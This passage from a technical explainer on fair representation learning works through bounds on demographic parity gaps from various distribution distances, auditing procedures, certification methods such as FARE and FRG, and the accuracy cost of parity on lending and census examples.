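We can't improve the bound without assuming more. Suppose group 0's scores have density 2 between 0.45 and 0.95. Group 1 has the same scores, except that the fifth of people who would have scored between 0.5 and 0.6 all score just under 0.5. Their scores drop by 0.05 on average, so $W_1$ is 0.01, and the gap at 0.5 is 0.2. If both groups have a density of at most $M$, the triangle extends to both sides of the threshold and the bound improves to $\sqrt{M\,W_1}$, which is 0.14 for $M = 2$ and $W_1 = 0.01$.

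The energy distance $\mathcal E$ needs a separate version because it squares the gap before integrating. The same triangle then gives

$$\delta\;\le\;\Big(\tfrac32 M\,\mathcal E\Big)^{1/3}$$

For $M=2$, an energy distance of 0.001 still permits a parity gap of 0.14.

Classifiers often give many people scores close to 0 or 1, where the density can be very high, but only the density near the threshold matters. In the example with $M=2$ and $W_1=0.01$, the density only has to stay below 2 within 0.1 of the threshold. The bound does not apply to a decision tree with a dozen distinct scores, or to any model that rounds its output, because the scores have no density.

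When the penalty is on the representation, the guarantee also depends on the head. If the head has slope at most $L$, the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores is at most $L$ times the distance between their representations. With the logistic head of slope 5, a $W_1$ of 0.02 on the representation allows a $W_1$ of up to 0.1 on the scores. For $M=2$, the bound on the parity gap is then 0.63, which is a weak guarantee.

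The bank could also soften the threshold by lending to nobody who scores below 0.4, lending to everybody who scores above 0.6, and raising the chance of a loan linearly from 0 to 1 in between. This rule has slope 5, so the gap in approval rates is at most $5\,W_1$ whatever the density. For the groups at 0.49 and 0.51, the gap falls from 1 to 0.1. But the outcome for borderline applicants is then random, which a bank may find hard to explain to them.

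### Theorems for the sigmoid metric

The sigmoid metric gives a better guarantee for decisions made with a threshold. It equals the largest parity gap of any rule that approves people when a weighted sum of their coordinates passes a threshold. A linear or logistic head with a threshold is such a rule, so its parity gap never exceeds the metric. Kim and colleagues prove this bound in an appendix with an unspecified constant, but the constant can be 1.

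The main theorems cover more flexible heads, but only for $\phi(t)=t^k$. With $k=1$, the result concerns the difference in mean scores, and with $k=2$, the difference in mean squared scores. A threshold is not a power, and sums of powers can't approximate it closely on both sides of the jump.

The first theorem is for heads that we can write as a blend of cosine waves. The total strength of the waves must be at most $a$, and the total after multiplying each wave's strength by its frequency must be at most $C$. For these heads,

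$$\text{gap}\;\le\;c_k\,d_{\text{sig}}(P_0,P_1)^{1/3}$$

where $c_k$ is a constant. The proof approximates the head with $n$ sigmoid units, each with a weight of at most $B$. For $k=1$, this gives

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;nB\,d_{\text{sig}}+\frac{2C'}{\sqrt n}$$

where $C'$ is another constant. More units reduce the approximation error but raise the multiplier on the metric. Choosing $n$ close to $d_{\text{sig}}^{-2/3}$ balances the two terms and produces the exponent of 1/3. With a metric of 0.001, for example, $n$ is 100 and both terms are about 0.1 before the constants.

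Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent "may not be tight", and a more direct argument improves it to 1. Each wave depends on $z$ only through one weighted sum $w\cdot z$. The groups' distribution functions for that sum never differ by more than $d_{\text{sig}}$. Integrating by parts, as we did for $W_1$, shows that the wave's gap is at most $d_{\text{sig}}$ times the total distance the wave travels up and down. If every coordinate lies between $-R$ and $R$, a wave travels at most $2R$ times its frequency. Adding up the waves gives

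$$\text{mean score gap}\;\le\;2RC\,d_{\text{sig}}(P_0,P_1)$$

and a similar bound holds for higher powers.

The second theorem already gives a linear bound for infinitely differentiable heads whose derivatives don't grow too fast. These include all heads of bounded norm in a Gaussian kernel's space. But the constant is too large for the bound to be useful numerically. In the proof, a factor of $e^{m-1}$ appears squared inside an exponential, where $m$ is the number of coordinates. For the 60 coordinates that Kim and colleagues used on the Adult data, that factor is about $4\times10^{25}$ before squaring.

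The wave argument gives a much smaller constant for the same kernel heads. With 60 coordinates between $-1$ and 1 and a bandwidth of 1, $C$ is at most about 48 times the head's norm. If the head's norm is 1 and the sigmoid metric is 0.01, the mean score gap is at most 0.96. This limit is still weak because the head's output must lie between $-1$ and 1.

### The theorem for the ReLU metric

Park and colleagues prove a result for rougher heads. They describe smoothness by a number $\beta$, which is roughly how many bounded derivatives the head has. At $\beta=1$, the head has a bounded output and a bounded slope but may have kinks. For a representation with $d$ coordinates and heads of size at most 1 in this sense,

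$$\text{gap}\;\le\;c\,d_{\text{ReLU}}(P_0,P_1)^{2\beta/(d+3)}\qquad\text{if }\beta<\frac{d+3}{2}$$

and the bound is linear if $\beta$ is above $(d+3)/2$. The constant $c$ depends on $d$ and $\beta$, and its value is unknown.

The exponent becomes very small in high dimensions. The table leaves out the constant and takes $\beta=1$.

| Coordinates | Exponent | Bound for a metric of 0.01 | Metric needed for a bound of 0.05 |
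|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2/11 | 0.43 | 0.00000007 |
| 60 | 2/63 | 0.86 | about $10^{-41}$ |

With the ReLU metric, a linear bound requires a head with more than 5.5 degrees of smoothness for 8 coordinates and more than 31.5 for 60. $W_1$ gives a linear bound for every head with limited slope, in any dimension. However, $W_1$ takes a lot of data to estimate in high dimensions, while the ReLU metric is much easier to estimate because its discriminator class is smaller.

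The exponent describes the worst head in a very large class, and some practical heads do far better. By the earlier argument about wider networks, a head with one hidden layer of ReLU units has a gap in average output, before any final sigmoid, of at most

$$\Big(\sum_j |a_j|\,\|w_j\|\Big)\,d_{\text{ReLU}}(P_0,P_1)$$

where $w_j$ holds the weights into unit $j$ and $a_j$ is the weight out of it. If the sum is 10, a metric of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1 in any number of dimensions. The developer can calculate this sum for a head in hand, though not for one that a vendor has yet to train.

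Park and colleagues state their theorem for every $\phi$ with limited slope, but one step of the proof wrongly assumes that if $\phi$ has slope at most 1, the gap in $\phi$ of the score can't exceed the gap in the average score. The bank whose groups both averaged 0.55 is a counterexample, because $\phi(t)=\max(t-0.55,0)$ has slope at most 1, yet its gap was 0.175 while the mean score gap was zero. The figures for $\beta=1$ still hold, because applying such a $\phi$ to a head with limited slope gives another function with limited slope. For smoother heads, the better exponents hold for the mean score gap, but the proof does not establish them for every $\phi$.

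### Setting a limit on the distance

Suppose the developer wants to guarantee a parity gap of at most 0.05. The largest acceptable distance depends on which distance it is.

| Distance | Heads and thresholds covered | Largest acceptable value |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation on the representation | Every head at every threshold | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid metric on the representation | Linear and logistic heads at every threshold | 0.05 |
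| Kolmogorov on the scores | The model that produced the scores, at every threshold | 0.05 |
| $W_1$ on the scores | The same, if one group's density is at most 2 | 0.0006 |
| Energy distance on the scores | The same, if one group's density is at most 2 | 0.00004 |
| $W_1$, MMD or ReLU metric on the representation | No threshold without further conditions on the head | None |

The limits for $W_1$ and the energy distance are too strict to verify in most datasets. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, chance alone produces a $W_1$ of about 0.004 between two samples of 10,000 people from the same distribution. These distances still make good training penalties, but they can't certify a threshold decision. A developer who knows the final model should therefore measure its parity gap directly.

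A developer who releases only the encoder has fewer options. The most practical may be to license it for use with linear heads, for which the sigmoid metric gives a bound at every threshold. A careful developer would still repeat the inner search many times, because a weak search understates the metric. Without a restriction on heads, the developer needs a bound on total variation or mutual information. Theorems for smaller function classes can't replace that bound. They show that unfairness disappears for the heads they cover as the metric goes to zero, but they rarely bound how much remains at the values that training reaches.

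### Rare decisions and small groups

Even a valid IPM bound can be too loose when approvals are rare. Suppose the total variation between two groups' representations is 0.3 and a bank approves 2% of group 0. The bound then allows group 1's approval rate to be anywhere from 0% to 32%. It allows the same difference of 0.3 whether group 0's rate is 2% or 50%, although a head that approves hardly anyone can create only a small difference.

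Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, replace the single number with a curve. For each rate $\alpha$ in group 0, the curve $g(\alpha)$ gives the highest rate in group 1 that any function in the class can produce:

$$g(\alpha)=\sup\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[v]\;:\;v\in\mathcal V,\ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[v]\le\alpha\,\big\}$$

They call it an integral probability boundary. A second curve gives the lowest possible rate.

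One of their examples has three categories of people and carries over easily to lending. Suppose the encoder sorts applicants into categories A, B and C, with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% in group 0 and 40%, 20% and 40% in group 1. The total variation between the groups is 0.3. To favour group 1 most, a lender approves the category with the highest ratio of group 1's share to group 0's, and moves to the next category only when everyone in the first is approved. That ratio is 4 for C, 1 for B and 0.57 for A. If the lender approves a fifth of category C, 2% of group 0 and 8% of group 1 are approved. To favour group 1 least, the lender starts from A, where approving 2% of group 0 means approving 1.1% of group 1.

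| Approval rate in group 0 | Range for group 1 from total variation | Range for group 1 from the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% to 32% | 1.1% to 8% |
| 50% | 20% to 80% | 29% to 71% |

The improvement is modest at mid-range approval rates and large at low ones. The curves also limit the ratio between the two groups' rates, which total variation can't do when approvals are rare. In this example, group 1's rate is always between 0.57 times and 4 times group 0's. A reviewer who applies the 80% rule needs a limit on this ratio.

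When the class contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the curve is the ROC curve of the best possible test for telling the groups apart. (A ROC curve plots a test's rate of correct detections against its rate of false alarms.) For a class that requires a search, Kulynych and Asoodeh use a weighted version of the IPM. They pick a number $\gamma\ge0$ and find

$$h(\gamma)=\sup_{v\in\mathcal V}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[v]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[v]\big)$$

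Let $h(\gamma)$ be the maximum of $\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[v]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[v]$ over the class. Then $\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[v]\le h(\gamma)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[v]$ for every $v$ in the class. The method computes this bound for a grid of $\gamma$ values and keeps the lowest one at each group 0 rate. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the ordinary IPM bound. In the example with three categories, $h(4)=0$, so group 1's rate is at most four times group 0's. Each value of $\gamma$ needs its own search for the maximum. If a search stops short, the computed $h(\gamma)$ can be too small and the bound invalid, as happens with an undertrained adversary.

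Kulynych and Asoodeh tested the method on Californian census records from 2018. They trained a generator on about 300,000 real records and compared its synthetic records with 75,763 real ones not used in training. They checked how well a demographic group's share of the synthetic data predicts its share of the real population, for 2,042 groups defined by combinations of features such as race, marital status and age.

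In this test, a "rare group" is the event whose probability the analyst wants to know, such as loan approval in the bank example. For rare groups, the lower limit from the IPM was always vacuous, while the curves gave informative lower limits. Some estimates became 15 percentage points more precise, and for the smallest group the two methods' bounds differed by a factor of up to 500. The curves do not solve the separate problem of having too few minority records to estimate a distance.

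The curve also doesn't improve the bounds from $W_1$. Adding a constant to a function with slope at most 1 changes neither its slope nor its gap, so the largest gap can occur at any average. The curve is therefore a straight line at a distance of $W_1$ from equality. This argument requires functions that can take any value, but approval probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so a curve might still help for heads with limited slope.

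Kulynych and Asoodeh recommend keeping the ordinary IPM for minimising the difference between two distributions, because a single number is easier to optimise than a curve. The curves are more useful in an audit after training, particularly for a scholarship or a job that only a few per cent of applicants get.

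## Checking a trained model

The guarantees above apply to the distance between the groups in the population, but the training log records the distance on the training data. The logged distance can be close to zero while the population distance is large. Chance can contribute to this gap but is usually not the main reason for it.

### Sampling error

Sriperumbudur and colleagues bound the difference between the sample and population values of any IPM whose discriminators are bounded. For MMD with a Gaussian kernel, their bound holds with 95% probability and works out to

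$$10.9\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right)$$

in any number of dimensions. With 10,000 people in each group the bound is 0.22, and if the minority has only 200 people it is 0.88. Such bounds are very cautious. Two samples of 10,000 from the same distribution typically have an MMD of about 0.01.

Park and colleagues prove a similar result for the ReLU metric. With 10,000 people in each group, the error is at most 0.077 plus a hundredth of an unknown constant, in any dimension. The Wasserstein bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ in $d > 2$ dimensions, and the review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) also concludes that high-dimensional Wasserstein estimates need larger samples. According to *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017), the rate for a single distribution can also change radically as the sample grows, so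 extrapolating from a few sample sizes is risky.

### Why these rates don't cover a fitted encoder

The rates apply to distributions fixed before sampling. Training breaks this condition because it adjusts the encoder to make the distance small on that particular sample.

As a linear example, suppose each record has 100 independent features with variance 1, and the two groups' means differ by a vector $D$ of length 1. The model scores people by their position along $D$, so the gap between the groups' mean scores is 1. The developer has a sample of 200 people from each group and removes the gap on that sample.

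1. Compute the difference between the sample means, $\hat D=D+e$. Each coordinate of the error $e$ has variance $1/200+1/200=0.01$, so over 100 coordinates its squared length is about 1.
2. Subtract from the scoring weights their component along $\hat D$. The mean score gap on the training data is now exactly zero.
3. Check what is left in the population. Since $e$ is nearly at right angles to $D$, the squared length of $\hat D$ is about 2, and the new weights are about $D-\hat D/2$. Their gap is $(D-\hat D/2)\cdot D\approx 1/2$.

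Half of the disparity remains even when the training penalty is exactly zero. If the scoring weights had been chosen in advance, the sampling error would have been only about 0.1. With 20,000 people in each group, the same procedure would leave a gap of about 0.01.

A neural encoder has far more freedom than this. In the extreme case, it could memorise the training records, give them all the same vector, and encode $S$ in the vector of every other record.

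A theorem for fitted encoders has to bound the error for every encoder in a class at once. Deka and Sutherland prove one for their own training objective, under technical conditions on the networks. Held-out data is simpler because the encoder is fixed before the sample is drawn, so the ordinary rates apply again. In the example, 200 new people from each group would give a gap of about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.07.

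### Differences at a scale the kernel misses

Fresh data doesn't help if the distance is insensitive to the remaining difference between the groups. Suppose an encoder outputs one number between 0 and 1, and the second decimal is always even in group 0 and odd in group 1. The values are otherwise evenly spread. With a bandwidth of 0.3, close to what the median heuristic would choose, the MMD between the groups is only about 0.014, but a head that predicts 1 when the second decimal is even and 0 when it is odd has a demographic parity gap of 1.

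At a bandwidth of 0.005 the MMD rises to 0.11, because each person now counts as similar only to people with nearly the same value. This is a reason to use many bandwidths at once, although a finite grid can still miss differences at scales below its smallest bandwidth.

### Minimising the power of a test

Deka and Sutherland build their method, MMD-B-Fair, around such a grid. They penalise the power of a two-sample test rather than penalising MMD directly. Power is the probability that the test correctly detects a difference between two groups.

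The standard MMD test gets its threshold by shuffling the group labels many times. Doing this at every training step takes perhaps a hundred times as many matrix-vector multiplications as the MMD itself, and in their trials the power rarely fell below about 0.5. They therefore use the power of a block test, which splits the sample into $b$ blocks of $B$ people and averages the squared MMD over the blocks. That average is roughly normal, so the power has a simple form:

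$$\rho=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt b\,\frac{\text{MMD}^2}{\sqrt{V_B}}-t_\alpha\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, $V_B$ is the variance of the estimate from one block, and $t_\alpha$ is 1.64 if the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time. When the groups match, $\rho$ equals that 5%. Training never splits anything into blocks. It estimates the two unknown quantities from an ordinary batch and puts them into the formula:

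1. Draw a batch (64 in the experiments) and compute the representations.
2. For each bandwidth in the grid, estimate the power of the test between the sensitive groups, and keep the largest value.
3. Do the same between people with different target labels.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers the first power, raises the second and reduces the classification loss.

A second version compares the sensitive groups within each target label, which aims at equalized odds.

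Both versions were tested on Adult, COMPAS and Health, with seven penalty weights and ten seeds. On COMPAS and Health, their trade-off between accuracy and fairness was about as good as the sigmoid metric's. On Adult, the equalized-odds version was clearly the best. However, gender and income were strongly related in the Adult training data and completely independent in the test data, so this result reflects robustness to that change more than ordinary performance.

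In the ablation, dropping the target-power term made little difference as long as the classification loss stayed. Replacing the sensitive power with a normalised MMD gave perfectly fair representations that were useless for predicting income, though a smaller weight on the MMD term might have avoided that.

New classifiers trained to recover the sensitive attribute did no better than always guessing the larger group, which is right 50% of the time on Adult, 66% on COMPAS and 76% on Health. The sigmoid metric gave the same result at slightly higher penalty weights. The classifiers easily reached 100% accuracy on representations from the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, even under a strong penalty.

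Matching the majority rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing the larger group can be the most accurate strategy even when the groups differ a lot, as in the earlier one-bit example. On Health, a parity gap of up to 0.68 could remain. Deka and Sutherland also ran a two-sample test with a kernel trained to find differences, though only on their own two versions, and found it far more sensitive than classifier accuracy.

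Their transfer experiment shows that a parity gap can remain. They trained the encoder to predict mortality risk on the Health dataset, then trained ordinary heads to predict five medical conditions. Each cell gives accuracy, then the parity gap in percentage points.

| Condition | Sigmoid metric | MMD-B-Fair, parity version | MMD-B-Fair, equalized-odds version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSC2A3 | 72.8%, 30.7 | 71.3%, 27.8 | 70.3%, 15.5 |
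| METAB3 | 72.4%, 45.5 | 70.7%, 34.4 | 69.4%, 17.9 |
| ARTHSPIN | 70.6%, 25.4 | 67.5%, 17.0 | 67.8%, 12.3 |
| NEUMENT | 68.0%, 27.1 | 67.1%, 13.2 | 67.3%, 5.5 |
| MISCHRT | 73.5%, 15.0 | 73.0%, 12.8 | 72.5%, 3.6 |

Oddly, the version designed for equalized odds has the smaller parity gap in every row. The sigmoid metric may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained without the reconstruction loss that helps with unknown tasks. I would not rely on the adversarial baselines at all, because the published table lists a gap of 47.7 points for one baseline in all five conditions and 34.9 for another, which looks like an error.

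### An audit, in order

The following procedure assumes that the developer releases a representation. If only a score leaves the building, treat the score as $Z$.

1. Set data aside before training starts, and let nothing depend on it, including the penalty weight and the stopping point. Split it into an attack set, for training classifiers and choosing kernels, and a final set, for measuring.
2. Freeze the encoder and recompute the training distance on the attack set, using an unbiased estimator where one exists.
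3. Train new classifiers on the attack set to recover the group. At least one should be larger than any adversary used in training, and one should be of a different kind, such as boosted trees. Give both groups equal weight. On the final set, average the accuracies within the two groups, double the result and subtract one. This is the parity gap of a head that copies the classifier's guesses, so the worst possible gap is at least that large, up to sampling error.
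4. Run a permutation test on the final set, with a kernel chosen on the attack set. Compute the squared MMD, shuffle the group labels, compute it again, and repeat 999 times. If only 9 of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(9+1)/1000=0.01$.
5. Train several heads for realistic tasks, plus a few that discriminate on purpose, and plot each one's parity gap against the threshold.
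6. Put intervals around the results, starting with the smallest group.

In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) give a good example of step 5. They trained 24 heads on one representation, half for accuracy and half for unfairness. Even some of the heads trained for accuracy were less fair than the small neural network used for the main results, so testing a single type of head would have understated the unfairness.

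For step 6, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all thresholds at once. With 95% probability, the true gap at every threshold is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.19}{n_0}}+\sqrt{\frac{2.19}{n_1}}$$

of the measured one. With 10,000 people in one group and 200 in the other, the margin is 0.12, nearly all of it from the smaller group. A measured gap of 0.03 then shows only that the true gap is below 0.15. This holds for one head; testing several needs a wider margin.

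| What the audit finds | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The distance is near zero on training data and clearly higher on the attack set | The encoder has overfitted the penalty | Stop earlier, use a smaller encoder, or add minority records |
| The distance stays low on new data, but a classifier recovers the group | The discriminator class misses the difference | Add smaller and larger bandwidths, or use a richer distance |
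| Classifiers do no better than chance, but the permutation test detects a difference | The difference is small or spread thinly | Decide whether its size matters; if so, raise the penalty weight |
| The gap is small at one threshold and large at another | The penalty matched averages, or scores bunch near the second threshold | Penalise the whole score distribution, for example with $W_1$ |
| The original head is fair and a new one is not | The first head ignored group information still in $Z$ | Penalise the representation, or release only the score |
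| The interval for the smallest group is too wide | Too few people | Collect more data, or call the result inconclusive |

A permutation test that finds no significant difference does not prove that the group distributions match, since a test on 64 people can easily miss a difference that a test on 6,400 would find. Once an audit has led to a change in the model, the final set has influenced the design, so the next audit needs a new set.

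### Certificates for every head

An audit can show that some head is unfair. A certificate bounds the parity gap of every head from above, including untested ones, but it requires restricting the encoder or making stronger assumptions.

*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) proves that if an encoder gives every record its own vector, there is always some population in which $Z$ determines the group completely but an auditor with a finite sample measures no gap. Group membership could follow any pattern across records, so the auditor's sample gives no information about the group of a vector it doesn't contain.

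Their solution is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of $Z$. Nearby vectors then overlap, so the sample is informative about vectors it doesn't contain. The auditor places a bell curve around each training vector, adds up the curves within each group, and guesses the group with the higher density. If every vector has length at most $T$ before the noise, the auditor falls short of the true worst gap by at most

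$$2e^{T^2/2\sigma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right)$$

on average, in any number of dimensions. With $T=\sigma$ and 10,000 people in each group, the limit is 0.066. With $T=3\sigma$ it is 3.6, which is useless, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 52 million people in each group. In one experiment on Adult they used $\sigma=0.015$. Unless the vectors there were extremely short, the theorem gives no usable number, and the case for the method rests on experiments.

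They compared it with two adversarial methods on two synthetic datasets: Swiss Roll, which consists of points on two shifted spirals, and DSprites, which consists of simple images with shape as the sensitive attribute. The table gives medians over 100 runs for the gap the auditor measured during training and the gap a new network achieved afterward.

| Data and method | Auditor | New network | Reconstruction error |
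|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Roll, cross-entropy adversary | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Swiss Roll, group-averaged adversary | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Swiss Roll, noise | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| DSprites, cross-entropy adversary | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| DSprites, group-averaged adversary | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| DSprites, noise | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Noise made the auditor far more reliable but made reconstruction much worse on Swiss Roll. Even with noise, the new network exceeded the auditor's value on both datasets, so that value is an estimate, not a strict limit. The developer should also release only one noisy vector per person, because a vendor who can request many copies can average the noise away.

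Jovanović and colleagues object that a bound on the average error gives no assurance about the one sample a developer actually has. Their method, FARE, restricts the encoder to a finite number of outputs. A decision tree sorts people into $k$ cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same vector. Total variation, which is hopeless to estimate for continuous vectors, then depends only on the mix of groups in each cell. The certificate takes three steps, each on a different part of the data:

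1. Use the training data to bound each group's share of the population.
2. Use a validation set to bound each group's share within every cell, with exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals. This limits how well any adversary can do in that cell.
3. Average these limits over a third set, and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality for the uncertainty about how many people fall in each cell.

With 95% confidence, no adversary's balanced accuracy exceeds the result, and no head's parity gap exceeds twice the result minus one. The only assumption is that the records are independent draws from the population where the model will be used.

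Small cells make the certificate loose. If a cell has 20 people from each group, the 95% interval for a group's share runs from 34% to 66%. If the groups were the same size and every cell were like this, the certified gap would be at least 0.32 even if the groups matched perfectly.

On Health, one representation gave an accuracy of 79.3%, a measured gap of 26.2 points and a certified limit of 39.1 points. All 24 heads stayed below that limit. The certificates were weaker on new tasks, ranging from 48 to 73 points for representations chosen to keep the measured gap within 20 points. Training took seconds, but the finite encoder loses information, so the best accuracy was up to 1.5 points below that of a model without any fairness step.

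*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (October 2025) describes FRG, a method that lets the developer choose both the limit $\varepsilon$ on the parity gap and the failure probability. FRG trains an encoder on most of the data, freezes it, and trains a separate adversary on the same records. On held-out data, it pairs people from the two groups and uses a t-test to compute an upper bound on the adversary's parity gap. If the bound is at most $\varepsilon$, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and doesn't try another candidate, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck. With 1,000 pairs, the t-test's margin can be as large as 0.037, so very small values of $\varepsilon$ need a lot of data.

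The guarantee assumes independent records, a sample large enough for the t-test, and an optimal adversary. The last assumption is the weakest, because the program only approximates the optimal adversary by training a network. Strictly, the test covers only that network. The network may be undertrained, which is a familiar problem with adversaries, but training it separately on a frozen encoder makes the problem less severe.

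In experiments on Adult with $\varepsilon$ from 0.04 to 0.16 and an allowed failure rate of 10%, FRG met its limit in at least 90% of 20 trials and nearly always returned an encoder. Several baselines met the limit on validation data but exceeded it on test data. Twenty trials are too few to confirm the 10% limit on failures, because even with no failures the true rate could be as high as 14%. FARE also met the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than $\varepsilon$ because they cover every head without assuming a good adversary. I think that tradeoff is worthwhile when the vendor may be hostile.

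### When the applicants change

All these certificates assume that future applicants resemble past ones. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, drop that assumption for a single classifier by calculating the largest parity gap over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance $r$ of the sample.

A classifier's decision about a person changes only if that person moves across the decision boundary. To find the worst case under a limit on total movement, the algorithm computes everyone's distance to the boundary, then moves people across it, starting with those who widen the gap most per unit of movement, until it reaches the limit. Moving a member of a small group has a larger effect on the gap because it changes that group's approval rate by more.

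If no one can move further than $r$, the worst gap is at most

$$\text{measured gap}+\frac{\text{share of people within } r \text{ of the boundary}}{\text{share of the smaller group}}$$

With 1% of applicants that close to the boundary, the second term is 0.02 for equal groups and 0.2 for a 5% minority.

With enough data, the worst-case gap around the sample provably exceeds the true gap with high probability. The required radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ records, but it includes a constant that depends on the number of model parameters and has no stated value. The method takes the recorded groups and labels as given, so it doesn't cover a change in the share of minority applicants or in their repayment rates.

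They drew 1,000 records from each of eight datasets, 10,000 times, and measured the fairness of one fixed classifier on every draw. The results varied widely, particularly on home-equity loan applications, so a fairness measurement from one sample can be unreliable even without a shift. On the loan data, they also retrained a support vector machine on each draw. The worst-case value with $r=0.01$ usually exceeded the true gap, as the theory predicts.

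### Why no finite checklist is enough

Passing a finite list of tests, however long, does not in general show that the groups' distributions match. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove this in *The Pokémon Theorem* for tests that compare the average of some function between the groups, such as the approval rate at a threshold. If the distributions differ, then for any finite list of tests the model passes, there is another it fails.

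The proof uses the mean embeddings $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ from the derivation of MMD. Each criterion corresponds to a vector $v$ in the kernel's function space and measures the difference $\langle v,\mu_0-\mu_1\rangle$. When a criterion is satisfied, this difference is zero, so $v$ is orthogonal to $\mu_0-\mu_1$. If the kernel is characteristic and the distributions differ, $\mu_0-\mu_1$ is nonzero. Scaling it to length 1 gives the vector for a new criterion, which is orthogonal to the vectors for all the criteria on the list. The difference this new criterion measures is exactly the MMD.

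In practice, criteria hold only to within some tolerance. If $m$ orthonormal criteria each hold to within $\varepsilon$, some further criterion must fail whenever the MMD is above $\sqrt m\,\varepsilon$. For 100 criteria and a tolerance of 0.01, this threshold is 0.1.

The theorem is about certifying exact equality. The criterion that fails may be one that nobody cares about, or may fail by very little. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the best criteria to check first are the directions in which the pooled data vary most. On COMPAS, the difference that remained after the best two directions was too small to measure.

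The theorem also does not apply when the representation takes only finitely many values. With continuous scores, groups can have equal approval rates at nine thresholds and still differ at a tenth. But if an encoder sorts people into $k$ cells, matching the groups' shares in $k-1$ of them makes the distributions identical. One of FARE's representations had six cells, so five comparisons would have been enough to check every possible head.

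## What parity costs in accuracy, and when it is the wrong target

An audit can show that a model has reached parity without showing that parity was worth reaching. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay a loan. A bank that approves exactly the people who would repay has a parity gap of 0.20, and it can close that gap only by rejecting some people who would repay or approving some who would not.

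### A floor under the error rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculate how many mistakes parity requires. The base rate of group $s$ (the share of its members with a positive label) is $q_s$, the share the model approves is $p_s$, and the model's error rate in that group is $e_s$.

1. Every approved defaulter and every rejected repayer is an error. If the approval rate differs from the base rate, there must be at least enough errors to account for the difference, so $e_s\ge|p_s-q_s|$.
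2. By the triangle inequality, $|q_0-q_1|\le|q_0-p_0|+|p_0-p_1|+|p_1-q_1|$.
3. The two outer terms on the right are at most $e_0$ and $e_1$. The middle term is the parity gap, which never exceeds the total variation distance between the groups' representations.

Rearranging gives

$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;|q_0-q_1|-|p_0-p_1|\;\ge\;|q_0-q_1|-d_{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

With a base-rate difference of 0.20 and a total variation distance of 0.05, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.15, so at least one group has an error rate of 7.5% or more. A bank that knew exactly who would repay could reach this minimum by approving the 60% of group 0 who would repay and 55% of group 1, made up of the 40% who would repay and another 15% who would default. It could instead reject 15% of group 0 who would have repaid, or divide the errors between the groups.

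The proof does not depend on how the developer trained the model, so the floor is the same for an adversary, a closed-form penalty and an adjustment made after training. Replacing the adversary may save computation but cannot lower the floor. The formula requires total variation or the measured parity gap, not a Wasserstein distance or an MMD.

The sum of the error rates gives both groups equal weight, whereas overall accuracy depends mostly on the larger group. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the groups' shares of the population, the same argument gives

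$$\text{overall error}\;\ge\;\min(r_0,r_1)\,\big(|q_0-q_1|-|p_0-p_1|\big)$$

In the example, if group 1 makes up 5% of applicants, the lowest possible overall error is only 0.75%. The bank reaches it by making all its mistakes in group 1, whose error rate is then 15%. A developer should therefore report accuracy for each group, because a small overall loss can hide a large one for the minority.

### Why the floor is not the price

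Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on the Adult data in 2019. In their version of the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned over $50,000, a base-rate difference of 0.197. They trained a network with three hidden layers, attached an adversary to the last one, and varied the adversary's weight.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Difference between error rates | Parity gap |
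|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

A penalty weight of 5 reduced the gap from 0.189 to 0.032 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but reduced the gap by only another 0.004. That additional loss of accuracy looks more like the result of a badly chosen weight than a necessary consequence of parity.

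Zhao and Gordon describe these results as consistent with their theory, but the experiment hardly tests the bound, which forces a loss of accuracy only when the unpenalised model's summed error is below the floor for exact parity. Without an adversary, the error rates summed to 0.275, above the floor of 0.197. At the highest weight, the sum was 0.360 and the floor was 0.169.

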